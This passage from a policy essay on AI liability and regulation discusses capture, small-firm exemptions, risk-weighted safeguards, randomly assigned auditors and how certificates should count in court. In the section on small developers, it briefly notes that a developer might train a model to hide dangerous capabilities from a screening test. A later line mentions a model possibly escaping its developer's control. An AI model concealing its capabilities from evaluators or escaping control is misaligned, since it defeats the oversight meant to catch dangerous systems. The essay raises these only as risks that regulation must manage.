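|---|---|---|
| Contracts that pass losses to the buyer | Payment cards | Common, mainly through liability caps |
| A law that makes only the operator liable | Nuclear power | None in force |
| Federal approval that blocks state injury claims | Fully reviewed medical devices | Covers any AI device that has had the full review |
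| A warning to a professional that satisfies the maker's duty | Prescription drugs and devices | Can apply to medical AI; the RISE Act would go further |

After a breach, card networks such as Visa could decide that a shop had broken the card security standard and collect money for the losses through the shop's bank. No AI developer or certifier has this power, and a liability cap does not let a vendor bill a customer's bank for other people's losses. If large buyers or insurers began to require a single AI security certificate, the certificate's contracts could create a similar power without any new law.

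Nuclear channeling is often a poor precedent for protecting AI developers, because it also provides for victims. The plant operator must compensate them without proof of fault and must carry insurance. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would have protected developers after a catastrophe without making any other company liable or requiring one to carry insurance. A closer copy of nuclear law would have required the business using the model to compensate victims and carry enough insurance to do so. Even then, it would be strange to make a bank, for example, pay for a flaw that only the developer could fix.

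*Riegel* and *Lohr* already matter for medical AI. The FDA has cleared most AI devices through its lighter form of review, so patients have a good argument under *Lohr* that they can still sue the maker. The two cases also show how generous it is to grant immunity in exchange for paperwork. Medtronic gained protection in *Riegel* only after the FDA had examined its catheter in depth, and was denied it in *Lohr*, where the FDA's review had taken 20 hours. The original version of SB 813 at least required a private certificate, while the RISE Act would give developers immunity for publishing documents that no agency had to approve.

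Certifiers may also face claims like those against TÜV. The AI Act requires the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems to carry liability insurance, unless a government takes on the risk. But most vendors can assess their own systems, so there may be no certifier to sue over the loan tool.

The wording of federal preemption could affect developers' liability more than any certificate. In *Riegel* the Court treated the duties that juries enforce as state "requirements", so a ban that seemed to apply only to state regulators also blocked injury claims. A federal AI law with similar wording could protect developers from lawsuits even if most of its supporters wanted only to stop states from writing their own safety rules. Congress can prevent this with a sentence like the one in the car safety law, and Anthropic said that its leaked draft preserved the states' common law on liability.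 *Geier* shows that developers could still argue that federal law blocks some claims despite such a sentence, especially if regulators deliberately give them a choice of safety measures.

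## Whether rules can be designed to avoid both effects

A third group accepts that companies will try to bend safety rules, and that badly drafted rules can burden small firms or leave buyers exposed to liability. They treat these as risks for drafters to manage, not as reasons to regulate less. Legislators who limit AI safety laws to the largest developers are acting on this view. Moss and Carpenter give its fullest academic defense in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. They complain that many people see deregulation as the only cure for capture, and compare them to a cardiologist who can diagnose heart failure but can't treat it without killing the patient.

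They also put their distinction between weak and strong capture in algebra. Let B be a rule's benefits, K its costs and C the value it loses through capture. Leaving aside a margin they allow for other options, capture is weak, and the rule worth keeping, as long as

B − K − C > 0

Suppose an AI audit law prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $40 million, and lobbying has reduced its annual value by $25 million. The law is still worth $35 million a year. Repeal would lose that amount, while a full repair would add $25 million. If lobbying had reduced the law's value by $70 million instead, the law would do $10 million a year of net harm. Repeal would then be better than leaving it alone, but a full repair would be better than repeal because it would restore a net benefit of $60 million a year.

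The companies that bent the rule will also lobby over its repair. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *The Possibility of Preventing Capture*, describe a centuries-old game of cat and mouse between the two sides. Nobody can measure C with much confidence because, as Carpenter admits in ProMarket, people have not agreed on the warning signs of capture. Moss and Carpenter suspect that C is rarely large enough to justify repeal, partly because some historical cases turned out to be weaker evidence of capture than their reputation suggests. In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, supposedly to please existing stations, but every major interest group supported the decision, including listeners. A few such cases make the familiar stories of capture less convincing, but they can't show how common capture is.

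### Exempting small firms

Exempting small firms is the most direct answer to the charge that safety rules create barriers to entry. The main drawback is that a firm may stay small to keep its exemption, and American accounting law provides a good test of whether firms do this.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor check the assessment. Regulators repeatedly postponed this for companies whose "public float", the market value of shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's check in 2010, according to *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016).

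*The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used the cutoff to isolate the requirement's effect. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, as the law intended, but compliance reduced the market value of small firms overall. Their audit fees doubled in the first year. The exemption therefore spared small companies these costs.

The exemption also changed how small companies behaved. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) compared exempt companies with slightly larger ones before and after the law. The exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. Regulators measured the float on one day a year, at the end of the second fiscal quarter, and in that quarter the exempt companies disclosed more bad news and reported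 lower earnings. The effects were weaker for companies further below the cutoff, which makes it more likely that the cutoff caused them.

A one-quarter dip in a share price does little harm to the economy, but lower investment is a real loss. Managers may also have had private reasons to avoid the auditors. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to avoid them.

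Investors in the exempt companies lost some protection too. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that the exemption saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. It also estimates that companies that failed to disclose and fix weak controls lost $719 million in operating performance, and that a $935 million fall in their market value was delayed. The lost operating performance alone is nearly twice the savings. I would not add the $935 million to it, because a delayed fall in the share price mostly moves money from the people who buy before the fall to the people who sell to them.

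France has a larger version of the same problem. Many of its labor laws apply to firms with 50 or more employees, and an unusual number of firms report 49. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), estimated that these laws act like a 2.3 percent tax on labor and cost France 3.4 percent of GDP. Much of that loss occurs because French wages don't fall to absorb the cost, so it would be smaller in a country with more flexible wages. The clustering at 49 is also weaker in payroll records than in tax returns, which suggests that some firms misreport their headcount rather than limit hiring.

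If crossing a threshold of $500 million in revenue added $5 million a year in compliance costs, a developer that keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar of revenue would need about $7.1 million more revenue ($5 million ÷ 0.7) to break even. It would therefore rather stop just below $500 million than end up between $500 million and $507 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year would pass through that range in about a week. With the same added cost at a $50 million threshold, the range would extend to $57 million and take about ten weeks to cross. Both delays are so short that few fast-growing AI companies would hold back their revenue to avoid either threshold.

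A compute threshold is easier to stay under, because a developer decides how long to train its model. Lawmakers can reduce both problems by averaging a firm's size over several years, so that a low figure on one day or in one quarter doesn't exempt it, and by phasing in duties as the firm grows.

### The small developer of a dangerous model

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A startup with 20 employees and less than $500 million in revenue could release a model that helps people make a biological weapon.

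Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes tying safeguards to risk instead, much as international banking rules require more capital from banks with riskier assets. His proposal covers the models that developers use internally. It scores a model m by

ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m)

where C is the effective computation used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, and 1 represents the most autonomous or most widely used model in the industry.

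The formula can understate the risk from the same startup that a revenue exemption misses. If the startup's model used as much computation as the leader's but had half the autonomy and a hundredth of the reach, it would score one two-hundredth as much, even though a single user could be enough for a biological attack. Mehta partly addresses this by setting a minimum value of R for highly capable models, and by tightening controls immediately when a model crosses a danger level announced in advance.

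The second of these is the better answer, and it would also work for publicly released models. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, could take a short screening test for the few most serious dangers, and only those whose models showed such dangers would have to adopt the expensive safeguards. A government laboratory could run the test for small developers at public expense. This depends on a test that detects the dangers reliably, and a developer might train its model to hide them. Mehta proposes a design but reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows how well such a system would work.

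### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Many AI bills rely on outside auditors, who may have reason to please the companies they audit. If a developer can choose among ten auditors and three of them are likely to fail its model, it will hire one of the other seven. Even without bribery, the strict auditors then lose business until they relax their standards or close. This is the reasoning behind Charlie Bullock's warning about the self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's leaked draft.

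The best evidence for his argument comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a firm that they chose and paid. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

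The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers went back, unannounced, to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

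Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit on particulates, a form of air pollution. Engineers re-measured these plants and found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

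The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't their customer. This is strong evidence that the incentives, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused the false reports.

Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so these plants risked the most from an honest report. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28 percent reduction in air and water pollution combined, but the fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also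 account for part of the average effect.

Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, they can't tell how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. They tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives neither the regulator nor the auditor any choice.

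Gujarat's experience suggests that licensing AI auditors would not be enough. Auditors there already had licenses. The regulator recertified each team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. The audits were still unreliable because the plant chose the auditor. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would be an improvement on self-certification, but neither a license nor the leaked draft's ban on tying an evaluator's pay to the result would remove the wish to be hired again.

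AI audits can be harder to re-check than pollution audits. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model could escape its developer's control. Re-checks would work better for narrower questions. For the loan tool, a regulator could keep a secret set of past applications from freelancers who repaid their loans, run the tool on them and compare its error rate with the auditor's figure.

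Random assignment is also harder when only a few firms can audit a frontier model and each needs months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. A three-year assignment made by the regulator would preserve most of the independence. Auditors could still become too friendly with developers because, as one expert told Wei and colleagues, they attend the same events.

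Central payment could also lower the barrier to entry. Suppose ten developers have a combined revenue of $40 billion, and each needs a $1 million audit. A levy of 0.025 percent of revenue would pay for all ten audits. A developer with $60 million in revenue would pay $15,000 instead of $1 million. The largest developers would object to subsidizing their rivals, and the regulator would have to stop auditors from overcharging a fund that always pays.

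### What a certificate should do in court

Lawmakers can let a certificate block a lawsuit, let it create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, or let the jury consider the audit as evidence. The choice matters most when the certifier has missed a safety problem.

In the earlier example, a developer that is liable for the whole loss can spend $8,000 on better training data and cut its expected liability from $20,000 to $5,000. Now suppose the developer already has a certificate that doesn't require better data. With immunity it owes nothing either way, so it saves the $8,000. With a presumption, let p be the share of otherwise successful claims that the presumption defeats. The better data then saves the developer

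(1 − p) × $15,000

This is more than $8,000 as long as p is below about 47 percent. The developer would therefore still have enough reason to fix the flaw if claimants could often rebut the presumption, but a presumption they could hardly ever rebut would work much like immunity.

Treating the audit only as evidence, as the final version of California's SB 813 does, is safer than letting it create a presumption. The best argument for a stronger reward, that companies won't volunteer for audits without one, doesn't apply if lawmakers require the audit, as Illinois did for large frontier developers. If lawmakers want a presumption, they could limit it to the harms the auditor tested for and withdraw it once the developer learns of a new failure. It should also cover a buyer that used the product carefully, or it will push claims toward the buyer.

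None of these choices would help the bank with the cap on the vendor's liability. Lawmakers would need to impose duties that a contract can't waive. They could forbid vendors to cap liability for a defect they knew about and concealed. The bank could then try to recover its full $4 million if the vendor had known that the tool misread irregular income and concealed it.

A much broader ban on liability caps would also create an entry barrier. A five-person vendor could not pay a $4 million claim and might not be able to afford insurance against one. Banks would prefer large vendors even more than they do now. Vendors would also raise their prices to cover the extra risk, and some buyers would rather accept the cap and pay less.

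I think duties to share information are a better place to start. A vendor that must disclose known failures, keep records and allow testing pays far less than one with unlimited liability, and the bank gets the information it needs to avoid a loss or prove what caused it. The EU's AI Act already requires some of this. Such duties help less once the bank is locked into the tool.

### Safeguards in the process

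Moss and Carpenter also review ways to protect rulemaking itself. Most of the evidence comes from case studies or comparisons between agencies, and is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts on the regulator's staff | Three US health agencies with their own scientists were more independent of industry than the firearms bureau | AI companies pay far more |
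| Disclosure of lobbying | Little; most experts interviewed about AI doubted that it would be enough | Informal influence is hard to record |
| Waiting periods before officials join the industry | None specific to AI | They may discourage people with current expertise |
| Funded consumer representatives | Case studies suggest they help when they are focused, expert and widely trusted | Consultation takes time |
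| Press scrutiny | Legislators in the early 1900s changed their usual votes more often after exposés | Reporters have to find out first |

One problem with comparing the agencies is that gun dealers have powerful friends in Congress, so the firearms bureau might have been weak even with excellent scientists. Technical staff still seem to me the most useful safeguard in the table, because the others depend on someone in government being able to tell when a company's technical argument is wrong. Wei and colleagues recommend full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology for this reason. They also point out that government ethics offices often don't know the AI industry well enough to recognize a conflict of interest.

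Press scrutiny has already had some effect in AI, since Anthropic might have left its draft bill alone if Politico had not published it.

AI rules also need a way to change. The compute thresholds, for example, began to go out of date within a year of SB 53 taking effect. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI, told Hashim that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Mehta proposes yearly reviews of what developers must report, with a faster procedure for emergencies, and would make the regulator's powers expire unless the legislature renews them.

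Each revision, however, gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule. An expiry date is especially risky if the main danger is weak regulation, because a company that wants the rule gone only has to delay its renewal. Expiry makes more sense for a power that officials could abuse, such as the power to halt a model. For ordinary safety duties, I would prefer a scheduled public review that leaves the rule in force until someone replaces it.

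Courts can strike down a rule that an agency can't justify, and the White House reviews the costs and benefits of major federal rules. Both checks apply mainly to rules that an agency has issued or proposed, and do much less about rules that industry has persuaded it not to write. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, in their chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, therefore propose that the White House also review agencies' failures to act. For AI, that could mean requiring a regulator to explain publicly why it had not updated an outdated threshold.
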